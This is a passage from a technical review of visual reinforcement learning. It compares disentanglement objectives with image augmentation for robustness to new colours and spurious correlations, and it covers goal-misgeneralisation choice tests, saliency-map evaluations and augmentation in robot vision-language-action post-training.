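The experiments tested only correlations with colour. A background video or a moving camera can create correlations that extend over many steps, so conditioning on one previous step may not be enough. The method also does not cover factors that cause changes in one another, as when two objects collide. It explores in the same way as SVEA, but an agent that deliberately varied its actions might discover the separate factors sooner.

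### Later tests with planted correlations

No one seems to have independently replicated the four-task comparison between SVEA and CMID by late 2026, though several later experiments introduce their own correlations. Dunion and colleagues have published the evaluation returns of every run, so other researchers can at least check the averages.

Hüyük and colleagues used mazes in which the agent has to deal with a key and a door of matching colour. In training, the agent could use the colour to tell which maze it was in. At test, the key and door were always grey, a colour absent from training. All the agents had almost no regret in training, but only the one that could not see the colours generalised well. An agent that could not see the door had to navigate by colour, and its representation distinguished only mazes of different colours. Most of its regret was recognition regret, so retraining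 the actor could not have solved the problem. The grey test both breaks the correlation and introduces a new colour, so it is less specific than a test that swaps two familiar colours.

Camera view can also act as a spurious cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested robot models that take a camera image and a written instruction. In training, each task went with a particular camera view. A model can then confuse the instructed task with the one associated with the view. The proposed remedy also works on the representation, by training the model to predict task-relevant features of future images while suppressing visual factors such as the camera view.

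Changing the data is another option, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows that it can work well with a real robot. The robot learned from demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. It had to pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared mostly with one background colour, which was white for the horizontal pull.

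When the researchers tested the policy with a white background throughout, it succeeded 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, making the book fall. Using their method, Cupid, they traced these failures to the demonstrations that combined a horizontal pull with a white background. Rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%, without any disentanglement objective. The policy was trained by imitation learning, where people can choose which demonstrations to keep. An agent that collects its own experience would need enough examples of the rare pairings before it could rebalance them.

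## Disentanglement methods compared with augmentation when appearance is new

A disentangled representation could also help when colour predicts nothing about the right action. A new colour would change only the numbers that encode colour, and the agent could still rely on the others. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea by training the encoder before the agent learned any task. The encoder was a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a penalty, weighted by β, that pushes its numbers towards independence. In one task, the agent learned to collect cans and avoid hats in a green room, then had to do the same in a pink one. Across tasks and algorithms, the median improvement over the baselines in changed scenes was 2.7-fold, and agents with better disentangled encoders transferred better (a correlation of 0.6). However, the encoder's training frames showed every kind of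 object in both rooms, so object type and room colour were uncorrelated by design.

### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proved that no method can disentangle arbitrary data from independent, unlabelled pictures alone. Suppose a pole's length L and colour C are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then (L + C)/√2 and (L − C)/√2 are also independent and follow that bell curve. A renderer that used this second pair as its settings could produce exactly the same pictures, equally often, so collecting more pictures would not reveal which pair is the real one. A representation that separates one pair mixes the other.

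DARLA's results are compatible with the theorem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that the theorem ignores, which may let some methods find the right factors in practice. These methods still need either built-in assumptions or extra information. Reinforcement learning automatically supplies some extra information because its frames arrive in order.

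### TED learns from the order of the frames

*Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* uses that order. Its method, TED, adds a small classifier to an ordinary agent. For each step in the batch, the classifier has to decide whether two observations are consecutive, and it sees three kinds of pair:

- the current observation and the next one
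- the current observation and one from another episode
- the current observation and one from a different moment in the same episode

Colours stay fixed within an episode, so the classifier can use them to rule out observations from other episodes, but it has to use positions and angles to rule out observations from the same episode.

If z is the representation of the current observation and z′ that of the other, the classifier's score is

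y = Σ_i [ |k_i·z_i + m_i·z′_i + b_i| − (p_i·z_i + q_i)² ] + c

where the remaining letters are trained weights. A high score means "consecutive". Suppose that for the seventh number k and m are 1 and b is 0, and that z₇ is 1. If z′₇ is 0.9, the first part of the term is 1.9. If z′₇ is −0.8, it is only 0.2. The squared part depends on the current observation alone, so it is the same in both cases.

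Each term compares a number only with its own later value. Because the encoder trains together with the classifier, it should learn numbers that each follow a recognisable pattern over time, which Dunion and colleagues expect to separate the factors. Proofs exist for factors whose statistics stay constant over time and for factors whose statistics change, but none covers the mixture of both found in an agent's episodes.

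Dunion and colleagues trained agents with colours that varied within a small range, then switched to an equally large set of unseen colours and continued training. They added TED to RAD on cart-pole, finger spinning and a robot arm's reaching task, and to SVEA on cart-pole, walking and reaching. TED improved both base methods on every task. In many cases the return barely fell at the switch, and in others it fell but recovered faster than without TED. On many of the tasks, RAD with TED also beat RAD agents that had trained on both sets of colours, apparently because the wider range of colours made the task harder to learn.

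TED was also added to PPO, an algorithm that learns only from data collected by its current policy. After training on 100 levels of each of two video games, PPO with TED returned to roughly its training performance on 100 new levels, but PPO alone did not.

One ablation suggests that separating the factors is only part of why TED helps. Dunion and colleagues replaced TED's classifier with a standard linear one, which lacks the number-by-number structure. RAD still generalised better with the linear classifier than with none, though not as well as with TED, so learning to recognise consecutive frames seems to help by itself.

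In the master's thesis *Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Haket (2025) reran TED with the original settings where possible and got different results from those published. In the coin-collecting game that both studies used, PPO alone learned faster than PPO with TED, although Haket used easier levels. RAD alone also recovered from a colour switch on cart-pole and finger spinning when training continued. But when the colours changed during an episode, RAD learned with TED but not alone.

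Haket also measured the critic's sensitivity to colour, using 10,000 pairs of images that showed the same state in training colours and in unseen ones. On cart-pole, the critic's value changed by 47 on average for RAD and by 11 with TED. On finger spinning, it changed by 11 for RAD and by 0.3 with TED. The cart-pole figure for RAD varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 41), but the average change was smaller with TED on both tasks. TED seems to reduce an agent's dependence on colour, though not reliably enough to prevent a drop in return on cart-pole.

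### Disentanglement scores do not rank agents by generalisation

Dunion and colleagues used an existing score to check whether TED separates the factors. The simulator makes 32 pairs of observations in which one factor, such as background colour, has the same value within each pair while all the others vary at random. The absolute differences between the paired representations are summed over the 32 pairs to form one sample. A linear classifier then predicts from the sample which factor was fixed. The score is the classifier's accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

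The scores below come from the comparison with SVEA, at the end of training and before the switch of colours.

| Task | CURL | DrQ | SVEA | SVEA with TED | SVEA trained on both sets of colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Walker | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Robot arm, reach | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

TED raised SVEA's score on all three tasks, as it did RAD's on the three tasks used in that comparison. When different methods are compared, however, the score does not reliably show which recovers faster from new colours. CURL and DrQ scored far higher than SVEA with TED on cart-pole but recovered more slowly. The score also depends on the network. DrQ scored 0.86 on cart-pole with the 11-layer encoder used here and 0.73 with the smaller one used in the comparison with RAD.

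The way the score works could explain the mismatch. If an encoder has learned to ignore all colours, which is the aim of strong augmentation, holding the background or floor colour constant has no effect on the representation, so the classifier can only guess which one was held constant. The score therefore penalises an encoder for discarding colour, even though discarding it is a good way to cope with new colours. CURL and DrQ use only weak augmentation, which does less to train their encoders to discard colour.

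A mixed representation can also score well. In the earlier encoder, whose two numbers are length plus colour and length minus colour, colour might typically change each number by 3 and length by 1. Fixing the length would then leave large differences in both numbers, while fixing the colour would leave small ones. A linear classifier could tell these cases apart almost perfectly, although neither number encodes a single factor.

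Haket tried the score but abandoned it as unreliable, because it depended heavily on the variety of the samples, the number of factors and the values chosen as labels. Even a perfect score would not show how the actor uses the representation. Dunion and colleagues acknowledge that an actor can still give some weight to a number that encodes colour, and suggest that this is why returns sometimes fell at the switch despite TED.

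### ALDA replaces unfamiliar values with known ones

Batra and Sukhatme, who argued that augmentation is a weak form of disentanglement, built a method called ALDA that uses no augmentation. ALDA tries to correct unfamiliar values in its representation before they reach the actor. Each number in the representation has its own codebook, a short list of permitted values.

1. The encoder turns each of the three stacked frames into 12 numbers.
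2. ALDA replaces each number with the nearest value in its codebook, which starts with 12 values evenly spaced from −1 to 1.
3. A small network combines the results for the three frames, so that the actor and critic can infer motion.
4. During training, a decoder rebuilds each frame from its 12 replaced numbers. The reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder, and another loss keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook values.

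For the replacement, ALDA computes a weighted average of the codebook values v, with weights proportional to exp(−β · |z − v|). With β at 100, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest value. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.25 for the number that encodes the angle of the walker's torso. The nearest starting codebook value is 0.27, so ALDA passes that on. If a new background colour shifts the output to 0.30, ALDA still passes on 0.27, and the actor is unaffected. If the colour shifts the output to 0.50, ALDA passes on 0.45 and the actor receives the wrong angle.

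Batra and Sukhatme trained agents in ordinary scenes on four Control Suite tasks: walking, cart-pole balancing, finger spinning and catching a ball in a cup. They tested them in heavily recoloured scenes and in scenes with both a shaking camera and a video background. Besides SVEA with random overlay, they compared ALDA with three methods that use no strong augmentation:

- DARLA
- SAC+AE, which adds image reconstruction to SAC
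- RePo, which learns a model of the environment and a representation meant to exclude background distractions

ALDA did better than these three in both kinds of test scene, and SVEA did as well as ALDA or better. Every method's return fell severely in the scene with the shaking camera and video background, though ALDA matched SVEA there on cart-pole balancing and finger spinning. Batra and Sukhatme suspect that the shaking disturbs what the agent has learned about how things move, in which case further training in the new scene may be unavoidable. Their comparison leaves out TED, which also learns a disentangled representation while the agent trains.

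They report that ALDA can outperform SVEA when SVEA's augmentation does not use photographs. To test this, they trained SVEA in the benchmark's mildly recoloured scenes and treated the recolouring as the augmentation. This agent did worse than ALDA in heavily recoloured scenes and about equally well with the shaking camera. It also did worse in the ordinary training scene, so its shortfall may come partly from learning the task poorly. They did not try random convolution, which gave SVEA its best scores in recoloured scenes in Hansen and colleagues' experiments. The result shows that training on a narrow range of colours prepares an agent poorly for a wide one, but not that ALDA is better than strong augmentation.

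It is also uncertain whether disentanglement explains ALDA's results. When Batra and Sukhatme stepped one latent number through the values in its codebook and decoded the results, the images tended to change in one respect, such as the angle of the left hip. They also found that separate numbers encoded colour, but only in an agent trained directly in recoloured scenes. The agents in the main comparison trained with fixed colours, so their data could not have taught the encoder to give colour a separate number. A new colour would probably change the numbers that encode posture instead, and ALDA could correct only small changes.

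Another ablation on the walking figure raises doubts about the replacement step too. Lowering β from 100 to 50, 10 or 1 hardly changed generalisation and improved performance in the training scene. With β at 1, ALDA blends all 12 values instead of picking the nearest one. This still limits extreme outputs, because with the starting codebook any output of 1 or more gives the same blend, about 0.37. Keeping outputs within their familiar range may therefore matter more than recovering a particular known value.

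The replacement step would not help against a correlation shift. If training included both red and blue poles, both colours already have familiar values, so ALDA has nothing to correct.

### Separating content from style with the help of augmentation

Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches in the 2026 method that outscored SVEA on most of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. The network splits each picture's representation into 100 numbers for content (μ) and 100 for style (ε), and the actor and critic receive only the content. Three losses shape the split:

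- Consistency: ‖μ_aug − μ‖²
- Cross-reconstruction: ‖z − d(μ_aug, ε)‖²
- Prediction: ‖P(μ_aug, a) − μ_next‖²

Here μ_aug is the content of the strongly altered picture, while μ, ε and the full representation z come from the unaltered one. A small network d reconstructs z, and another, P, predicts the next content after action a.

The consistency loss penalises any content that changes when the augmentation changes the picture. Cross-reconstruction rebuilds the original representation from the altered picture's content and the original's style, which fails if the content includes the altered colours. Wang and colleagues add the prediction loss because content could still include irrelevant things such as the agent's shadow. This loss probably doesn't remove them, because a shadow moves with the body and is therefore easy to predict, and a colour that never changes during an episode is even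 easier.

Since the augmentation determines what counts as style, this method needs a suitable augmentation as much as SVEA does. Wang and colleagues ran enough variants to compare the effect of the losses with that of the augmentation:

| Task and test | SVEA, overlay | SVEA, overlay and conv | Content and style, overlay | Content and style, overlay and conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, random colours | 972 | 977 | 882 | 984 |
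| Finger, easier videos | 808 | 904 | 866 | 966 |
| Finger, harder videos | 335 | 650 | 464 | 833 |
| Cart-pole, random colours | 832 | 842 | 751 | 857 |
| Cart-pole, easier videos | 782 | 828 | 749 | 847 |
| Cart-pole, harder videos | 393 | 592 | 519 | 725 |

Averaged over the six rows, adding random convolution to the overlay raises SVEA's score by 112 points. Replacing SVEA with the content-and-style method, while keeping overlay alone, raises it by only 18. With overlay alone, the more elaborate method is worse than SVEA in three of the six rows, including both tests with random colours. (SVEA's overlay scores are the ones that Hansen and colleagues published in 2021, so some of its 112-point gain could come from differences between the two sets of runs.)

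The extra losses help even when both methods use both augmentations. The content-and-style method leads SVEA by 7 and 15 points with random colours, a negligible difference, but by 183 and 133 points with the harder videos. With five runs each, the finger-spinning lead is about nine times its standard error and the cart-pole lead about 2.3 times. But using both augmentations, without the extra losses, closes about three fifths of SVEA's original gap on the harder videos.

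The reconstruction target also matters. When Wang and colleagues made the network reconstruct the image instead of the encoder's representation, the return on finger spinning with the harder videos fell from 833 to 486. A network that has to reconstruct every pixel must keep details the agent does not need. This may also handicap ALDA, which learns its representation by reconstructing images.

### Values outside the training range

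All these methods assume that representing factors separately makes new values easier to handle. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested that assumption without reinforcement learning in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021). Using 17 approaches, they trained more than 2,000 models to read factors such as size, colour and position from pictures. Four of the approaches were disentanglement methods, including the one from which TED takes the form of its classifier. The test pictures contained new combinations of familiar values, values in gaps within the training range, or values beyond it.

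Every approach had trouble with these tests, and the disentanglement methods did worse than ordinary supervised networks. When a factor lay beyond the training range, the models' predictions moved towards its training average. Schott and colleagues measured this with the ratio

r = |prediction − training average| / |true value − training average|

If the training poles average 1 metre and a model estimates a 2-metre pole at 1.4 metres, the ratio r is 0.4. Most of the measured ratios were below 1.

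Among the disentanglement models, those with higher disentanglement scores tended to predict better (a correlation of 0.63), though the strength of the link varied between datasets and tests. When the researchers supplied a representation that was perfectly disentangled on the test pictures too, a simple network predicted the factors almost perfectly. The difficulty is getting an encoder to produce such a representation for pictures unlike those it was trained on.

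When only one factor was new, the models still predicted the familiar factors fairly accurately, and so did supervised networks with no disentanglement objective. An ordinary encoder may therefore give an agent part of what TED and ALDA are meant to provide, such as an estimate of posture that stays accurate when the colour is new.

Treating an unfamiliar background colour as a familiar one does no harm, because the colour is irrelevant to the task, and ALDA is designed to do this. Pole length is relevant, so an agent that treats a 2-metre pole as a 1.4-metre pole could mistime its swing. Recolouring cannot help with the longer pole either, because it does not change the pole's length in the training images.

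### When augmentation is enough, and what each approach costs

For new colours, strong augmentation does about as well as an explicit disentanglement objective, provided that the random changes in training cover those in the test. SVEA with both augmentations comes within 15 points of the content-and-style method, and SVEA with overlay does at least as well as ALDA. In the tests on planted correlations, by contrast, adding CMID to SVEA more than tripled its cart-pole return after the correlation was reversed.

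An explicit objective helps somewhat, even alongside good augmentation, when backgrounds replace the floor as well as the sky. Neither SVEA's overlay nor ALDA handles a shaking camera adequately. The case for using an objective without augmentation is strongest where nobody can foresee the changes, but there is little direct evidence for it beyond ALDA's lead over an SVEA agent trained on mild recolouring.

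Augmentation takes fewer resources to add than disentanglement. SVEA puts twice as many images through the critic in each update, but it needs no extra network, and it needs a collection of photographs only if it uses overlay. *DEAR* (Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba, 2024) measured the extra resources that some explicit disentanglement objectives need when added to DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ. Its own method separates the agent's body from its surroundings with two losses. One trains half of the representation to predict a mask of the body, and the other keeps the two halves dissimilar. SEAR, an earlier method, also predicts the mask but reconstructs the whole image too.

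| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Training time per episode (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 12.86 | 12.55 |
| With TED | 12.87 | 16.19 |
| With DEAR | 14.09 | 16.11 |
| With SEAR | 16.21 | 18.02 |

TED adds almost no parameters but makes training 29% slower. SEAR is the slowest of the four because it reconstructs the image. DEAR takes about as long as TED and also needs the masks. Pore and colleagues got the masks from the simulator, but a real robot would have to estimate them from its sensors.

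Explicit objectives also take time to tune. The best weight for TED's loss ranged from 0.25 to 200 across tasks and base methods, and on cart-pole alone it was 100 with RAD and 0.5 with SVEA. ALDA's users have to choose how many numbers the representation contains, and on the walking task ALDA did worse with more than 12. The training return may not reveal the best setting, because it can be good even when the weight is too low for good generalisation. Anyone who tunes on recoloured scenes instead has to decide which colours to include, much as they would when choosing an augmentation.

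## What attention maps and choice tests show about trained agents

As the example of the two poles showed, an agent's training return may not show which cue it uses. A choice test gives more direct evidence. It separates two cues that always occurred together in training and records which one the agent follows. An attention map, or saliency map, marks the pixels that most affect a network's output.

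### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials), not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent still navigates well but pursues an unintended goal.

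Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. Shrinking the agent's images to 64 by 64 pixels had erased the line in about half of a sample of 100 mazes and the gem in about a fifth. They built smaller mazes in which both objects were always visible and the agent could reach either without crossing the other. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

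They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

Most agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, even though the agents differed only in their random seed.

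### How the colour channels explain part of the choice

A digital picture stores separate red, green and blue values for each pixel. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
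| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that learned to use the red channel cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the agents which chose the green line had learned to use the green channel. If so, shape must have mattered to those agents too, because the gem is as bright as the line in that channel.

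The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were spread unevenly over the channels, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. Agents that favoured green over red also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the other (R² = 0.56).

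That leaves 44% unexplained, and another result contradicts the explanation. A separate 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries signal. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in that channel, so these agents should have chosen a yellow line over a red gem. They split about evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this.

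To look for rare behaviour, researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Most of the comparisons between augmentation methods used five runs or fewer. A mean over so few agents can combine those that follow colour with those that follow shape, and it will almost never include a one-in-500 outlier.

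### Colour does not always win

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually outweighed colour in agents' choices. They trained 108 agents, most of them on two goals in succession, to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the rest.

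The size of the effect depended on which colour and shape were used. In a model fitted to these and 190 further agents, the strength of a cross was 8.9, red 4.5, a diamond 3.5 and black 1.6, so red counted for more than a diamond but less than a cross. Shapes were also much easier to see than in Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes, where a cell was only two or three pixels wide. Poor visibility cannot fully explain why colour won there, because it often won in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes too, where the shapes were clear. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training sequence, so their results do not show how much the seed matters.

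Their two-stage agents also provide evidence of why an easy cue persists. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, such as its colour, the agents learned to value the new feature much less than when the goals shared nothing. This fits the earlier argument that once colour leads to the reward, little training signal remains for learning about shape.

### What recolouring could settle

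Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not test augmentation, so we can only infer its effect in their mazes. Random convolution mixes the three color channels differently each time, so no single channel would show the line reliably. It should therefore reduce the differences between seeds that come from the choice of channel. Random overlay should reduce them less, because a yellow line blended with a photograph still tends to be yellower than its surroundings.

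Recolouring would not guarantee that the agent follows shape instead of colour. Each training maze contains only one goal object, so an agent could succeed by going to whatever stands out from the floor and walls. In the choice test, such an agent would pick the gem and the line about equally often. Adding an unrewarded gem to the training mazes would require the agent to use shape. With SVEA, the line would also stay yellow in half of the critic's images and all of the actor's, so colour could remain useful. The experiment is feasible, since training 100 agents with random convolution would take about 67 hours on one graphics processor if augmentation did not slow the runs.

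The reward fits "go to yellow things" as well as "go to lines", so it can't establish which cue is the right one. Whoever chooses recolouring as the augmentation has already decided in favour of lines.

Recolouring also cannot remove a cue that lies in an object's position. In the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it at test, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a few exceptions were not enough in Dunion and colleagues' tasks, where SVEA still did badly after the reversal even though 5% of training episodes had the rare pairings of colour and body.

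### From a gradient to a saliency map

A choice test needs cues that an experimenter has thought to separate. A saliency map needs no such guess. For the critic, the simplest kind is the gradient

M = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂s

which measures how much the estimated value changes when each pixel changes slightly. If raising one pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the value by 0.2, its gradient is 20. The calculation uses backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative gradients along the way.

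Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, used guided backpropagation and kept only the highest 2% or 5% of the values, depending on the task. In scenes with the harder video backgrounds, the maps of SVEA agents included background pixels as well as the body. Their own method, SGQN, adds two objectives to SAC to prevent this:

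- Consistency: [Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M_ρ, a)]², where M_ρ is the thresholded map and s ⊙ M_ρ is the picture with all other pixels blacked out. The critic has to give both pictures the same value.
- Mask prediction: from the encoding of a strongly altered picture, an extra network has to predict the map of the unaltered one.

With the harder videos, the mean return over five tasks was 468 for SVEA and 748 for SGQN. Adding only the consistency loss to SAC gave 362, and adding only mask prediction gave 375, so the two objectives work much better together.

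*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SVEA and SGQN focus on roughly the right regions in ordinary pictures but shift to other regions when the background changes. The paper's method, SCPL, applies the consistency loss to altered pictures as well. It also trains the encoder to predict the next representation and the reward, and penalises the actor for changing its action probabilities when the picture is altered.

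AUC and F1 measured how well the marked pixels in each method's maps matched the task-relevant region on the harder videos. AUC is the probability that a relevant pixel ranks above an irrelevant one. F1 combines the share of marked pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that are marked.

| Method | Mean return | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 145 | 0.811 | 0.341 |
| SVEA | 467 | 0.833 | 0.462 |
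| SGQN | 747 | 0.862 | 0.463 |
| SCPL | 853 | 0.908 | 0.566 |

SVEA and SGQN have almost the same F1 score, although their returns differ by 280 points. The methods rank in the same order by AUC as by return, but four methods are too few to establish a link. A better-placed attention map is therefore weak evidence of a better agent.

The penalty on the actor addresses the concern that SVEA's invariance may not reach the policy. Adding it to the consistency losses raised the mean return from 733 to 819, though with only three runs per task. Sun and colleagues support the penalty with a bound on the lost return that shrinks with α², where α is the largest difference between the action probabilities on the two pictures. Their proof leaves out the loss at the first step where the actions differ. Their own lemma supports a weaker bound,

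lost return ≤ 2αε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the most that a single action's value can differ from the policy's average. Similar actions on both pictures still guarantee similar returns, but the guarantee tightens more slowly.

### Why better returns do not validate the maps

SGQN's gain may have little to do with attention. Bertoin and colleagues note that the consistency loss resembles SVEA's critic update with masking as the augmentation. The mask blacks out at least 95% of the image, usually including most of the floor and shadows, which the harder videos also remove. The critic could therefore benefit from training on masked images even if the map explained its decisions poorly. A comparison with equally large masks chosen without the critic's gradients would help separate the two explanations.

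Results from simulated robot arms also suggest that the gain depends on the test. With new backgrounds and complex table textures, Sun and colleagues measured a mean return of 47 for SVEA, 42 for SGQN and 65 for SCPL.

A correlated cue such as the pole's colour is a further problem, because SGQN's mask, like DeGuV's, would keep the pole's pixels and their colour. A map that highlights the pole also doesn't show whether the critic uses its colour or its length. The maps of CMID's encoder have the same limitation.

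In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue against treating saliency maps in general as explanations. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used such maps and found that only three had support from further experiments. They then tested three plausible claims by changing the state of a game and checking whether the map and the behaviour changed as expected.

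In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The maps highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlight did not reliably follow the gap.

In the maze game Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Replacing the score with random numbers lowered the agent's reward but hardly changed the maps, so they gave almost no indication of when changing the score would do harm. Measurements showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, although nearby enemies seemed to stand out more.

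Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Song and colleagues used their maps to suggest a hypothesis, then tested it by blacking out the *Sonic* scoreboard that the maps had highlighted.

### Testing the critic and the actor separately

A saliency map of the critic also does not establish what the actor uses. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the values, but being near the end of the level raised them considerably. To help identify what raised them, they made saliency maps of the critic, which highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin.

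They then made the wall passable. The critic had learned to value the wall and gave its highest values just before it, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. But the actor had learned to move right, and in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

Their agents used PPO, in which the actor learns from the critic differently than in SVEA, so the mismatch may not be the same size in SVEA. SVEA could still have one, because its actor and critic have separate layers after the shared encoder. Haket's test on 10,000 image pairs measured only the critic's response to colour.

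A fuller check of the two poles would render the same position and speed four times, with a short and a long pole each in red and in blue, and record both the critic's values and the actor's push. If the push changes with colour at a fixed length, the actor uses colour, regardless of what the saliency map highlights. Repeating the check at many positions would show how often colour affects behaviour, and running full episodes with the reversed pairings would show how much relying on colour lowers return.

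## Tests on robots and vision-language-action models

SVEA and most of its successors trained small networks from scratch, and SVEA's robot arm was simulated. Many robots now run on much larger pretrained models. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the saucer", and outputs the robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text from the internet, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations.

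In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. Some groups then post-train the model with reinforcement learning. Augmentation is safer in imitation learning because the recorded action is correct whether the table is brown or purple. Each reinforcement learning update uses the model's own value estimates and action probabilities, and altered images can distort both.

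### Augmenting only the critic

Reinforcement learning alone seems to add little visual robustness beyond what imitation provides. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used each method to train a VLA model to put objects into containers in simulation. Reinforcement learning did much better than imitation when the objects or the robot started in new positions, and somewhat better with unfamiliar objects and instructions. It only matched imitation with unfamiliar tables, textures and image noise.

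Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, tested whether augmentation could help when post-training two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with PPO. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They applied random overlay to images only during updates, so the models always saw ordinary images while acting. When they altered the critic's images, they weighted the critic's errors on ordinary and altered images equally, as in SVEA.

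They then tested the models on 1,662 modified versions of LIBERO tasks, taken from the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five kinds of change: textures, lighting, object layout, camera position and sensor noise.

| Images altered in the update | π0.5, training tasks | π0.5, changed scenes | GR00T, training tasks | GR00T, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
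| (Before reinforcement learning) | 78.8 | 56.7 | 42.0 | 27.0 |
| None | 93.2 | 73.9 | 95.4 | 66.0 |
| Critic's only | 98.0 | 81.7 | 97.4 | 66.0 |
| Actor's only | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Altering the actor's images destroyed both models' abilities, even on tasks they had already partly learned. Altering only the critic's images was safe and raised π0.5's success in changed scenes by 7.8 points. GR00T gained nothing from overlay, but shifting the critic's images by up to 10 pixels raised its success by 10.0 points, to 76.0%.

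As with small networks, each augmentation helped most with the changes it resembled. Overlay raised π0.5's success under sensor noise from 40.7% to 67.8%, while shifts raised GR00T's success with new camera positions from 39.4% to 58.8%. On both models, combining the two worked less well than the better one alone. The strength of the overlay mattered less, since π0.5 did better than without augmentation whether the added photograph made up 10% or 90% of the picture.

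The collapse is hard to doubt, since all four runs with altered actor images ended near zero. The sizes of the gains are less certain because each setting had only one training run. On camera positions and sensor noise, the π0.5 run without augmentation led by up to 12 points in the middle of training and fell behind only in the final quarter. All seven critic-only settings tried on π0.5 finished ahead of it, but they were all compared with that one run, which may have scored low by chance.

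The baselines also complicate the earlier finding about reinforcement learning. Even without augmentation, PPO raised π0.5's success rate in changed scenes from 56.7% to 73.9%. But the model had not mastered the training tasks before PPO, so more imitation learning might have improved it by a similar amount.

### Why altering the actor's images failed

PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions that the robot has already taken. For each action, it computes the ratio

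w = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which compares the action's probability now with its probability when the robot took it. Once w has moved outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops pushing it further out.

If both probabilities come from the same picture, their ratio, w, starts near 1. Suppose the robot took an action with probability 0.5, but the model assigns that action a probability of 0.1 given the overlaid picture. Then w is 0.2 before the policy has learned anything. If the action turned out worse than expected, PPO ignores the step, because a ratio this low normally means that training has already discouraged the action enough. If it turned out better, the step has a fifth of its normal weight. Grooten and Vanschoren found that PPO ignored a larger share of steps when they altered the actor's images, and they think this caused the collapse.

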